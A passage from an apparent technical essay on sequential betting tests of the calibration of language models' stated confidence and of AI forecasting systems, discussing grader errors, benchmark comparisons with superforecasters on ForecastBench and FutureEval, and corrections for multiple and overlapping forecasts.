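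The decimals of π can serve as random numbers that anyone can check. Taken in pairs, the first ten decimals, 1415926535, give 14, 15, 92, 65 and 35, one number for each answer. An answer is right if its number is below the true accuracy in percent, so the third and fourth answers are wrong. The table shows the run until the bettor's capital passes 20.

| Answers | Errors | Errors expected from the stated figures | Capital |
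|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 8 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| 40 | 11 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| 50 | 12 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| 57 | 16 | 8.3 | 31.6 |

The bettor's capital halves between the 40th and the 50th answer because the system makes only one error there. The 57th answer, an error at 95 percent confidence, raises the capital from 16.6 to 31.6, and the analyst rejects calibration. If the system had been right exactly as often as it claimed, it would have made ten errors by this point with the same stated confidences, and the bettor would have 0.5 left.

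The rejection doesn't show which confidence levels are miscalibrated. All 12 answers given with 100 percent confidence were right, although the true accuracy at that level was 90 percent, and six of the errors came at 60 percent confidence.

### Answers given at 100 percent

If the bettor had taken a stated confidence of 100 percent literally, a single error at that confidence would have made her capital infinite. Henzi and colleagues set aside stated probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 as "special but uninteresting", which is reasonable for a bank's model of loan defaults, but language models give such probabilities more often. In *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling*, the share of answers with a token-based confidence of exactly 1 varied widely between model families, and was only 0.1 percent for Llama 3.1 405B.

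Taking a report of 100 percent literally is defensible, since a system that claims certainty and is wrong has made a false claim. But 100 percent is often a rounded figure. As noted earlier, most confidence reports from chat models without a reasoning mode are multiples of 5, so 100 may stand for anything from 97.5 up. The analyst can then test whether these answers are right at least 97.5 percent of the time. With q = 0.9, an error multiplies the capital by 4 instead of making it infinite.

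If the system reports whole percentages, the corresponding limit is 99.5 percent, and an error multiplies the capital of a bettor with q = 0.9 by 20. If that error came first, the analyst would reject calibration based on a single grading decision. With q = 0.98, an error would multiply the capital by 4, so rejection would require more than one error.

The rounding rule must also keep q from going above the limit. Suppose the analyst replaces 100 percent with 97.5 percent and the bettor uses q = 0.99. If the system is always right, her wealth grows by 1.5 percent per answer and passes 20 after 197 answers. She would then reject the system as underconfident even though its claim of 100 percent was true.

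### Mistakes by the grader

When a grader marks correct answers as wrong, the system looks overconfident. Suppose the grader does this to 3 percent of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one. A calibrated system that states confidence p then appears to be right with frequency 0.97p. The table shows how many answers, on average, a bettor who knows this apparent frequency needs to wrongly reject the system as miscalibrated.

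| Stated confidence | Apparent accuracy | Answers until a false rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 67.9% | 2,890 |
| 90% | 87.3% | 796 |
| 95% | 92.2% | 408 |
| 99% | 96.0% | 118 |
| 99.9% | 96.9% | 39 |

A grader that makes occasional mistakes may do little harm when the system reports 70 percent confidence, but it can make the test useless when the system reports near certainty, because the grader's mistakes can then far outnumber the system's expected errors. An anytime-valid guarantee does not protect against this, because it applies to the grades whether or not they are correct.

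If the analyst knows that the grader rejects at most 3 percent of correct answers, she can allow for it by betting against 0.97p instead of p. When the system is badly overconfident, this adds fairly little to the number of answers needed. For a system that states 90 percent confidence and is right 80 percent of the time, the number rises from 67 to 84.

She can estimate the grader's error rate by having an expert check some of the answers. In 1,000 answers that a calibrated system gives at 90 percent confidence, the grader would mark 127 wrong, 27 of them by mistake. Checking the answers marked wrong is therefore the most efficient way to find false rejections. But correcting only those errors would favour the system, so the expert should also check a random sample of the answers marked right, without seeing the stated confidence. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) describes a way to decide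 when to stop such an audit. The method runs two bets for every possible value of a score, one that the true value is higher and one that it is lower, and keeps the values that neither bet has ruled out. The resulting interval is valid after every audited label.

Answer keys contain mistakes too. In 2025, FutureHouse investigated Humanity's Last Exam and suggested that about 30 percent of its answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The exam's team partly replicated the finding. If that figure is right, a calibrated system that states 90 percent confidence would appear right only about 63 percent of the time in those subjects, and a test would reject its calibration after about 12 answers. Some of the calibration error in the February figures may therefore come from mistakes in the key. The organisers have kept correcting the questions in a separate version of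 the exam. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page reports a new release of the corrected version on September 17, 2026, intended for use when leading models reach the "noise ceiling" of the original set.

### Phrases and unanswered questions

When an AI system says it is "very likely" right, an analyst must assign a probability to the phrase before she can test the system's calibration. Suppose such answers are right 85 percent of the time. If she reads the phrase as 90 percent, the system is overconfident, and a bettor who knows the true frequency rejects calibration after about 245 answers. If she reads it as 80 percent, the system is underconfident, and the bettor rejects calibration after about 357. She can define each phrase as a probability in the prompt or estimate the probabilities from a pilot set. If she estimates them, she is testing her estimates along with the system.

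Numerical scales can have the same problem. The study of logical proofs treated a confidence level of 2 as a probability of 25 percent, but a system that had not been shown this conversion might have used level 2 for a different probability.

Abstention changes which answers the analyst tests. Suppose a system states 90 percent confidence on 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones, and is right 90 percent of the time on the easy ones and 50 percent on the hard ones. Its overall accuracy is 74 percent, and the test would reject calibration after about 29 answers. If an update makes it decline the hard questions, the remaining answers are perfectly calibrated. Users may well benefit from that change, but the system's confidence on hard questions hasn't improved.

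Requiring an answer to every question, as suggested earlier, changes the prompt, so the analyst is testing a slightly different forecaster. She can report results with and without the forced answers. She also needs a rule for replies such as "I don't know, confidence 95 percent". The figure probably refers to the "I don't know", so grading the reply as a wrong answer given with 95 percent confidence would create false evidence of overconfidence.

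Some systems report nearly the same confidence for every answer. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* proposes screening for this before testing calibration. The screen checks whether stated confidence carries information about individual answers, and classes each combination of model and response format as valid, indeterminate or invalid. A model that fails may still pass with a more elaborate prompt. A calibration test of a model that fails is still valid, but its result will concern little more than the model's average accuracy.

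### Sequential methods already in use

There seems to be no published sequential test of whether a language model's stated confidence is calibrated. Researchers have applied the components of such a test to related problems, most often to measuring accuracy with fewer graded answers.

*CELEUS* (2026) starts with a fixed pool of questions and grades them one at a time. It is more likely to select questions whose outcomes are likely to be informative, and uses rough predictions for those it has not yet graded. To keep the estimate unbiased, it divides each correction to these predictions by the probability of selecting that question. The resulting interval for accuracy remains valid whenever the analyst stops. In experiments, the method reached its target precision with 54 to 62 percent fewer graded answers than competing methods.

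Such an interval can also serve as a crude calibration test. The analyst can collect the system's confidence on the whole pool without grading anything. If the average is 90 percent and the interval for accuracy runs from 72 to 80 percent, she can reject claim (a), that average confidence equals overall accuracy. This test would miss errors that cancel across confidence levels or subjects. If her claim is about questions in general, not only those in the pool, *CELEUS* adds a correction that depends on the size of the pool. With 2,500 questions and half of a 5 percent error allowance assigned to the correction, the interval widens by about three percentage points on each side, however many answers she has graded.

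In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) use earlier models' results to predict which questions a new model will get right, and use those predictions to choose questions. Picking questions at random sometimes worked better. If some questions have a very small chance of being picked, the bettor could lose a great deal on a surprising outcome for one of them, so she has to keep all her bets small. An analyst who builds a calibration test may therefore lose little by starting with a random order.

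Other methods help decide what to do with a single output. *E-valuator* (2025) applies to agents, which are systems that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands. It uses scores that a separate model assigns after each action to test, while the agent is still working, whether the task will end in success. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) uses past failures to turn such scores into evidence for or against releasing an output. Neither tests the agent's own forecast of success. To test that, an analyst would record the forecast at a fixed point, such as before the first action, and count each task as one outcome even if the agent revises its forecast along the way. A forecast made at the end, when the agent has seen its own results, needs a separate test.

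*Certified Adaptive Refresh* comes closer to a calibration test. It bets against the claim that a document-retrieval system's miss rate stays within a certified allowance across all its configurations. But the allowance is a property of the procedure, not a confidence the model attaches to each answer.

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, distinguishes confidence, which comes from the model, from validity, which depends on whether a statement of uncertainty holds under the conditions in which people use the system. The paper argues that analysts should study whole interactions, including retrieved documents and user feedback, because each prompt may depend on earlier answers. It proposes using sequential alarms to monitor calibration and other properties, but reports no test on data.

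User feedback is a risky outcome measure because users don't report right and wrong answers equally often. Suppose a calibrated system always states 90 percent confidence, and users report 20 percent of its errors but confirm only 5 percent of its right answers. Its accuracy in the feedback would be 69 percent, and the test would reject its calibration after about 18 reports. An analyst can avoid this by grading every interaction in a random sample.

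## Testing AI forecasting tools on real events

Nobody can grade an event forecast until the question resolves, so evidence about AI forecasting tools grows only as fast as events happen. ForecastBench, FutureEval and the Metaculus Cup are three public records that compare AI systems with people. All three rank forecasters by accuracy, so an analyst who wants to test calibration needs the individual forecasts.

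### The live records

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 yes/no questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from time series such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts. The other half are market questions, taken from platforms such as Polymarket, where people bet on events or forecast them. Entrants include standard models run by the Forecasting Research Institute and systems from outside teams, which may search the web or combine several models. The human benchmark is 39 superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, who answered one round in July 2024.

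Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, works out from the benchmark's code how it scores market questions. It subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts are due from the forecaster's own Brier score. The average difference d is negative if the forecaster beat the market. The published index is

100 × (1 − √(d + C)),

where C is the average Brier score of the market prices. The superforecasters have d = −0.0173, and C was 0.0769 in August 2026, which gives them an index of 75.6. In April it had been 80.3. Their forecasts had not changed, but C had risen because later questions were harder for the market. Anyone who compares ForecastBench scores from different dates should therefore use d.

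Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, describes FutureEval as a leaderboard of models that all receive the same prompt, a series of tournaments for bots, and human baselines. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots answered 297 scored questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. The professionals had three days per question and could discuss it, while the bots had an hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus then compared the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots, chosen by their results on the other questions. This is a good design because people and bots answer the same questions at nearly the same time, and no bot is selected because it was lucky on the questions used for the comparison.

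The head-to-head score for a question is 100 × log(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability), using the probability each team gave to the actual outcome. A negative score means the Pros did better. The table gives the average scores from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Metaculus and Wilson, 2026).

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
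| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The last interval follows from the score and its p-value of 0.935.

The Metaculus Cup is an open contest in which people and AI systems answer about fifty questions a season, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI system won it for the first time on September 5, 2026, and that other AI systems came second and fifth. Fifty questions are too few to separate strong entrants. In the spring FutureEval tournament, the top ten bots' average scores ranged from 13 to 19, with intervals about 8.5 points wide on nearly 300 questions. On fifty questions,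 the intervals would be about 21 points wide. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with one of the competing companies, likens such tournaments to exhibition matches.

### What the records reveal about calibration

There seems to be no published calibration curve for the systems that led these rankings in 2026. Metaculus says FutureEval's scoring evaluates both calibration and accuracy, but a single score combines the two.

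In Metaculus's analysis of bots from the first two quarters of 2025, correcting the bots' yes/no probabilities with a fitted logistic curve improved their Brier score by 0.016. Such a correction cannot improve the score by more than the calibration loss, so the typical gap between stated probability and frequency was at least √0.016, or about 13 percentage points. A bettor who knew the curve would have needed fewer than 100 outcomes to reject the hypothesis that the bots were calibrated. The current leaders are probably better calibrated, since Metaculus's *FutureEval* reports that most winning bots now apply such a correction themselves.

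Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, built a more elaborate correction. A small language model reads the question and a larger model's forecast and returns a distribution over possible probabilities, whose mean becomes the new forecast. The small model learns from outcomes and from how much human forecasters agreed. On 1,614 Metaculus and Polymarket questions that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, this method generally gave better-calibrated and more accurate forecasts than the standard corrections did. With only one yes/no outcome per question, a calibration test can't distinguish a narrow distribution with a mean of 0.6 from a wide one with the same mean, because both give the event a 60% chance.

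### Comparing two forecasters

Most disputes over these records are about which of two forecasters is better. Sequential tests can also make this comparison, and they come in two versions with different null hypotheses.

Henzi and Ziegel (2022), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, test the claim that forecaster A is never worse than forecaster B. Under this null hypothesis, A's expected score on the next question is at least as good as B's, whatever has happened so far. Suppose A states a, B states b, and the true probability is r. The expected Brier score of A minus that of B is then

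(a − b)(a + b − 2r).

A is at least as good exactly when r lies on A's side of the midpoint m = (a + b)/2, or on the midpoint itself. The bettor therefore trades at the price m, whereas in a calibration test of A she would trade at a. Their e-value is

1 + λ × (A's score − B's score)/c,

where c is the most by which A can beat B on that question, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of her capital that the bettor risks. If A states 0.9 and B states 0.7, the midpoint is 0.8. With λ = 0.125, her capital is multiplied by 0.875 if the claim is true and by 1.5 if it is false. These are the factors for a rival probability of 0.7 against a stated 0.8. The threshold is again 20.

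Choe and Ramdas, in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, ask instead which forecaster has been better on average so far. They estimate the average expected score difference with a confidence sequence, which is valid at every look, and let its width adapt to how much the score differences vary. A simpler version for Brier scores is

average score difference ± (1/t) × √((V + ρ) log((V + ρ)/(ρα²))),

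where t is the number of outcomes, V is the sum of (a − b)² over all questions so far, and ρ is a positive number that the analyst fixes in advance to make the interval tightest at the record length she cares about most. Two forecasters who always agree have a V of 0 and exactly equal scores.

Tests of the two hypotheses can lead to different conclusions from the same record. Suppose an AI system says 0.9 and a human team says 0.7 on every question. Half of the questions are about economics, where 90 percent of the claims come true, and half are about politics, where 70 percent do. The AI's expected Brier score is better by 0.04 on economics and worse by 0.04 on politics, so the average difference is zero, and the confidence sequence narrows around zero. But a bettor who knows each question's subject can reject "the AI is never worse" after about 106 politics questions and "the humans are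 never worse" after about 82 economics questions. Both rejections are correct, but neither shows that one forecaster is better overall.

Testing the average is more natural for a leaderboard, because a ranking means only that one forecaster did better over the questions asked. The stricter hypothesis suits someone who already uses A and wants to know whether B would ever add anything. Neither test measures how well the forecasters would do on future questions about other subjects.

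Choe and Ramdas apply their method to ten seasons of Major League Baseball, about 25,000 games. They compare the news site FiveThirtyEight's win probabilities with those implied by Las Vegas betting odds. Baseball games are close to coin tosses, and good forecasters rarely disagree much about them. If two forecasters differ by four percentage points on each game, the formula above (with ρ = 5) gives an interval of about ±0.0008 after 25,000 games. If one forecaster's probabilities were exactly right, the other's Brier score would be worse by 0.0016 on average, and the interval would typically exclude zero after about 6,600 games, or nearly three seasons. If the true difference were smaller, ten seasons might not be enough to detect it.

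### The parity dispute

On July 16, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best was Cassi AI's, with a one-sided p-value of 0.41 against the null hypothesis of equal accuracy. Two xAI systems had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14. Cassi's system was also the first model to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

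Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, replied eight days later in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the institute was comparing constantly improving machines with one set of human forecasts from July 2024. Those forecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss and update do better. The company also pointed out that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really dataset questions. It also cited the institute's earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt.

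The objection about teamwork is sound, but it limits what the benchmark measures without showing that the measurement is wrong. The institute warns that its comparison relies on statistical extrapolation and grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* raises a related worry, that people and machines answered different questions. Dominus checked part of this by reweighting market questions by how uncertain the market was. The superforecasters' adjusted score moved only from −0.0173 to −0.0179, so differences in market uncertainty between the two sets of questions do not explain the result.

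A bigger problem is that only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved. Dominus gives their score a 95 percent interval of −0.0354 to −0.0016, and gives Cassi's system, which scored −0.0220, an interval of −0.0403 to −0.0055. The two sets of questions do not overlap. If we treat them as independent, the interval for the difference between Cassi and the superforecasters runs from about −0.029 to 0.020. Cassi's system could therefore be better or worse than the superforecasters by more than 0.017, which is the superforecasters' whole advantage over the market.

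A high p-value does not show that two groups forecast equally well, because a short record usually produces one even if they don't. FutureEval's last two seasons illustrate this. The summer gap of 0.26 points is closer to zero than the spring gap and has a p-value of 0.935, but its interval is wider, so it rules out less. The interval includes a lead of 6.5 points for the Pros, about the difference between giving 75 percent and 70 percent to events that happen. Metaculus warned in its spring report that that season's result should not be confused with a tie.

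To establish that two teams are nearly equal, an analyst chooses a margin before the season, say three points, and tests the null hypothesis that the teams differ by at least that much. Rejecting it is evidence that they are nearly equal. In the usual version, called an equivalence test, she analyzes the data once and rejects the null hypothesis at the 5 percent level if the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. In spring that interval ran from about −4.3 to 1.8, so she could have established parity with a margin of five points but not three. With the variation between questions seen in spring, two exactly equal teams would need about 310 shared questions for an 80 percent chance of passing with a margin of three points, and about 2,800 with a margin of one.

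In the sequential version, the analyst uses a confidence sequence and stops when the whole interval lies within the margin. Allowing checks at any time makes the interval wider, so the spring interval would grow to roughly −6.8 to 4.3.

Repeated looks matter more for ForecastBench, which updates its leaderboard nightly. Someone who announces that an AI has passed the superforecasters "for the first time" has picked a night when the score was favourable and the best of several hundred entries. Cassi's index first exceeded the superforecasters' on June 29, after many nights on which it or another system might have done so by chance. A p-value for one look at one system doesn't account for either choice.

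The evidence still favours the view that the gap between bots and Pros has become small. FutureEval compares bots with current Pros working together, not with a frozen baseline, and the bot team's deficit fell from 20 points to about one in a year. Good Judgment cited Metaculus's earlier competitions, in which the Pros led by a large margin, but the two latest results no longer show such a lead. However, nine of the ten Pros still finished above every individual bot in the spring, and four did in the summer.

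### Copying the market

ForecastBench shows its entrants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus calculates that someone who submitted that price as their forecast would have had an index of 70.9 in August 2026, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than 70.9.

The institute runs its own baseline models with and without the market price. They score 51.5 without the price, barely above the 50 they would get for answering 50 percent every time, and 68.1 with it, which is still worse than copying the price. A high score on market questions may therefore owe more to the market than to the model. A system that repeats the price also has the market's calibration, so a test of its calibration is a test of the market's.

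Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test that compared forecasts of US Federal Reserve interest rate decisions from an AI system, the market and superforecasters. The AI performed as well as the market and, according to its explanations, relied heavily on market-based trackers. The Federal Reserve schedules only eight rate-setting meetings a year, so the result is based on few outcomes.

An AI system that knows more than the market can make money by betting, and the factor by which its capital grows, apart from fees and deposits, is an e-value against the claim that prices are fair. According to the Hindustan Times, the AI forecasting company FutureSearch has increased a $100,000 portfolio on the prediction market Kalshi by 6 percent since June by betting where its AI disagrees with the price. That is a factor of 1.06, which is hardly any evidence. One of the developers behind Preseen,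 another such company, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, a factor of about 55,000. This would be overwhelming evidence for a trader chosen in advance. But the newspaper mentions him because his return was the sixth best in Kalshi's history, and with so many traders, someone was bound to do well.

### Many forecasters at once

An analyst who tests K forecasters and wants at most a 5 percent chance of any false rejection can set α = 0.05 and raise the threshold from 1/α to K/α. Under the null hypothesis, each forecaster's bettor reaches K/α with probability at most α/K, so the chance that any of them does is at most α. This holds even if the forecasters answer the same questions and run on the same models. By this standard, the Kalshi trader's factor of 55,000 would be significant only if he were one of at most 2,800 traders.

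Dominus compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price in August 2026. To correct for that many comparisons at the 5% level, a sequential test would require a bettor's capital to multiply by 527/0.05, or 10,540, instead of 20. The natural logarithm of the capital would have to reach 9.3 instead of 3.0, so each forecaster would need about three times as many outcomes as it would if tested alone. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus did not use e-values, but the reported scores and intervals allow a rough estimate. Even with the best fixed stake chosen in hindsight, a bettor would have multiplied her capital only about 20 times by backing Cassi against the market and about 7 times by backing the superforecasters.

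That comparison is slightly unfair to the entrants, because the score uses the price on the due date, which none of them was shown. The price they were shown had a Brier score about 0.008 worse. If the same difference applies to their questions, using that price instead raises the two figures to roughly 260 and 65, still far below 10,540.

Dominus argues that these two need no correction because other people had already named them. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start. The argument is much weaker for Cassi, because the institute named that system for its score on largely the same questions. Only questions that resolved after July 16 could give an uncorrected test of the claim that Cassi beats the market.

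The K/α threshold is strict because it guards against even one mistake. An analyst screening hundreds of systems may accept a few false rejections if they make up a small share of the total. The expected share of false rejections is called the false discovery rate, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is the usual way to control it. Wang and Ramdas (2022) give a version for e-values in *False discovery rate control with e-values*. The analyst ranks the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which the k-th is at least

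K/(kα).

She then rejects the null hypothesis for the top k forecasters. With 527 entries, each rejected forecaster must have an e-value of at least 10,540 if k is 1, 1,054 if k is 10, and about 24 if k is 442.

The proof bounds how much each true null hypothesis adds to the expected share of false rejections. If the procedure rejects k hypotheses, each false rejection adds 1/k to the share. A rejected hypothesis has an e-value of at least K/(kα), so 1/k is at most α/K times that e-value. An e-value has an expected value of at most 1 when its null hypothesis is true, so each true null hypothesis adds at most α/K to the expected share. At most K null hypotheses are true, so the expected share is at most α.

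The ordinary procedure for p-values has this guarantee when the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways, while the e-value version needs no such condition. Dominus applied the ordinary procedure and found 442 entries significantly worse than the market and none significantly better. The choice of procedure probably had little effect on this result, because 437 of the 442 were also significantly worse when tested individually with two-sided 95 percent intervals. If all 527 entries were equal to the market, about 13 would appear significantly worse in these individual tests by chance.

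Metaculus ran into the same problem on a smaller scale when it surveyed bot makers about their methods. Four of the 33 features it asked about were associated with performance at the 5 percent level, when chance alone would produce one or two. None remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### A calibration test on one of the streams

There seems to be no published sequential calibration test on ForecastBench or FutureEval, although FutureEval's head-to-head scores are very close to one. For a yes/no question, the bot team's score is 100 times the logarithm of q/p if the outcome is yes, or of (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it is no, where q is the bot team's probability of yes and p is the Pros'. A bettor testing the bots' calibration can use the Pros' forecasts as the rival probabilities. The logarithm of the bettor's capital is then the bots' total deficit divided by 100.

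In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team lost by an average of 20.03 points on 93 questions, for a total of 1,863. A bettor who used the Pros' forecasts against the bots would have multiplied her capital by e^18.6, or about 120 million. In spring 2026, the bots lost by an average of 2.51 points on 63 yes/no questions, and her capital would have ended at only 4.9. So the test rejects the calibration of the 2025 team and does not reject that of the 2026 team. (These products treat the questions as if each had resolved before the next one opened, which was not the case.)

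The 2025 result rejects claim (d) when the available information includes the Pros' forecasts. This means the Pros knew things that the bots' probabilities did not reflect, but the bots could still have had a perfect reliability diagram. The rejection may also depend on a handful of questions, since a single question adds 322 points if the bots gave the actual outcome a 2 percent chance and the Pros gave it 50 percent.

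To test whether a bot's stated probabilities match how often events happen, an analyst needs a rival based on those probabilities alone. Metaculus's own bots suit this test because each keeps the same model and prompt for a whole season, whereas other teams may change theirs at any time. Before the season, the analyst could split the bettor's money between two rules. One multiplies the stated log odds by 0.7 to bet on overconfidence, and the other multiplies them by 1.4 to bet on underconfidence. If the bot's forecast is 5 percent, the first rule gives a q of 11 percent, and the money on that rule is multiplied by 2.26 if the event happens and by 0.93 if it doesn't. The analyst can use the previous season's forecasts as a pilot set to choose the two multipliers.

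A FutureEval season like the spring one has about 166 yes/no questions. That is just enough to detect overconfidence in a system that is right 80 percent of the time when it reports 90 percent confidence, but far too few if the system is right 85 percent of the time. ForecastBench has 250 market questions in every round, but about half have prices within 0.05 of 0 or 1, where a forecast close to the price provides little evidence for or against calibration.

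On ForecastBench, the analyst can also use the price shown in the prompt as q. If that price equaled the true probability of each event, the institute's baseline models, which score 68.1 when they see the price, would fail the test after fewer than 90 questions on average. One round would therefore usually be enough once its questions had resolved. Lack of information wouldn't excuse a failure, because the better forecast was in the system's prompt.

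Before she starts, the analyst has to remove the forecasts in the ForecastBench files that the benchmark filled in for skipped questions. Systems may skip up to 5 percent of the questions, and the benchmark records a forecast of 50 percent for each one skipped. If a system skipped 12 questions that the market put at 2 percent and none of the events happened, a bettor who used the market price against these filled-in forecasts would multiply her capital by (0.98/0.5)^12, or about 3,200, even though the system never made them.

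## Questions that resolve late, together, ambiguously or never

The betting test assumes that the bettor learns each outcome before she places the next bet. This rarely holds for event questions. A FutureEval season has many questions open at once, several questions can depend on the same event, and some resolve months before others or never. Each of these can make the test reject a calibrated system. The repairs work, but they leave fewer outcomes to test, take longer or require extra assumptions.

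### Fifty questions about one election

Suppose a system gives the favourite a 90 percent chance in each of fifty seats at one election. The polls have an 80 percent chance of being roughly right, in which case each favourite wins with probability 0.975, and a 20 percent chance of being badly wrong, in which case each wins with probability 0.6. Each favourite's overall chance of winning is 0.8 × 0.975 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.9, so all fifty stated probabilities are correct.

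A bettor who uses q = 0.8 and multiplies the fifty factors will often reject this system anyway. If the polls are badly wrong, about 20 favourites lose, and her capital rises to 0.889^30 × 2^20, or about 31,000. Eleven losses are enough to take it past the rejection threshold of 20. The false alarm rate is therefore about 20 percent, four times the permitted level. Multiplying is fair if she learns each outcome before the next bet, or if the outcomes are independent, but here one polling error affects all fifty seats.

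She can average the fifty factors instead. The average is 1.33 with 20 losses and about 0.92 with the one or two losses expected when the polls are right. These two results have chances of 0.2 and 0.8, so their weighted average is 1, as the null hypothesis requires.

Averaging the e-values is valid however closely the outcomes are related, as it is for repeated samples of one question. The bettor puts one fiftieth of her capital on each seat, and each bet is fair. She can also use unequal shares if she fixes them beforehand. According to *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), the geometric mean is valid too, but the arithmetic mean is never smaller. Vovk and Wang's *E-values* (2019) proves that no rule that treats all the e-values alike usefully improves on the arithmetic mean.

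The drawback is that one election now provides very little evidence. Even if the polls failed every time, the bettor would need eleven elections to reach 20.

Separate probabilities for fifty seats don't determine how the outcomes are related, so an analyst who wants more evidence from one election has to ask the system for a joint forecast. In *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023) take forecasts made up of many complete scenarios, reduce each scenario and the actual outcome to one number, and check where the actual number ranks. Suppose the system supplies 99 scenarios for all fifty seats, and the analyst counts the favourites' wins in each. If the scenarios are calibrated, the actual count is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, with ties broken at random. A bettor who suspects that the scenarios are too similar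 can put a quarter of her capital on each of the two extreme ranks. If the actual count lands on one of them, her capital is multiplied by about 25, so a single election can be enough to reject calibration.

A count of wins misses some errors, such as when the system had the right total but wrongly expected neighbouring seats to move together. Allen and colleagues therefore recommend several simple summaries, each covering one feature of the forecast.

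Many question sets contain less duplication than this. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, sorted 4,974 resolved questions into 4,119 groups by shared event or series. An analyst can average within each group and multiply across groups. For groups that are open at the same time, multiplying assumes that their outcomes are independent given what was known when the system made its forecasts. A war or a financial crisis can break that assumption, so a rejection may reflect a shared surprise rather than miscalibration.

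### Forecasts that overlap in time

A system that forecasts three months ahead every month always has several forecasts open. It makes its February forecast before the January one resolves in April, so the bettor can't simply multiply the two factors.

Arnold and colleagues split such a record into interleaved series. For forecasts three months ahead, the first series contains the forecasts from January, April, July and October, the second those from February, May, August and November, and the third the rest. Within each series, every forecast resolves before the system makes the next one, so the bettor can multiply the factors as usual. With a lag of k periods there are k series, and her total capital is the average

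(C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₖ)/k,

where Cⱼ is the capital in the j-th series.

This average is a valid e-value at any date fixed in advance, but not if she can stop whenever she likes. By March she may have learned that her January bet is going badly, and she could stop while her capital still looks high. Choe and Ramdas (2024), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, show how much such information can matter in a related problem. They simulated a betting process that is fair only to someone who sees just a particular summary of the data. When they stopped it at the first run of five zeros in the raw data, its average over 10,000 runs was 1.39, although the null hypothesis was true.

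One repair is to let the bettor decide to stop at any time, but to make her wait for the bets that are still open and count them too. Another is to raise the threshold. The analyst takes the highest capital that each series has reached so far, averages these peaks, and rejects calibration when the average reaches

e × log(k)/α,

where e is Euler's number, about 2.718. Ville's inequality limits how high each series is likely to climb, whatever else the bettor knows. The factor e × log(k) is the price of combining k such limits when the series may depend on each other in any way.

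A simpler rule is to reject when any one series reaches k/α, as in a test of k separate forecasters. The table compares the two thresholds at the 5 percent level.

| Lag k | Average of the peaks | Any single series |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.7 | 40 |
| 3 | 59.7 | 60 |
| 6 | 97.4 | 120 |
| 12 | 135 | 240 |

For lags of 2 and 3, the simpler rule is almost always at least as good, because an average of 59.7 requires at least one peak of 59.7 or more. At a lag of 12, the averaging rule is better when all the series grow at a similar pace, and the simpler rule is better when one series accounts for most of the growth.

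The analyst can also keep the threshold at 20 and count every open bet at its worst possible result. Arnold and colleagues warn that this can be very conservative, since some bets on numerical forecasts can lose nearly everything. For yes/no claims, it often lowers the total only a little. With a stated probability of 0.9 and q = 0.8, the worst result multiplies the total by 0.889, so each open bet lowers it by about 11 percent.

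Splitting the record delays rejection far more than any of these corrections does. Rejecting a system that says 90 percent and is right 80 percent of the time can be done with 67 outcomes, which monthly forecasts one month ahead supply in less than six years. With forecasts three months ahead, the record splits into three series, and each receives only four outcomes a year and takes nearly 17 years to collect 67. Averaging across the series shortens the wait somewhat, because the series that by chance has the strongest evidence dominates the total.

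The same problem arises with inflation forecasts at horizons of up to 12 months. In its rank-based tests, *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* places no bets on the first ten outcomes of each series, so that the estimates behind the bets are stable. At a horizon of 12 months, this means ten years without a bet. The paper also treats a sustained rise in capital as informative even if the capital stays below the threshold. Such a rise is a reasonable guide to where a model is going wrong, but it has no guaranteed false alarm rate.

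### When yes comes early and no comes late

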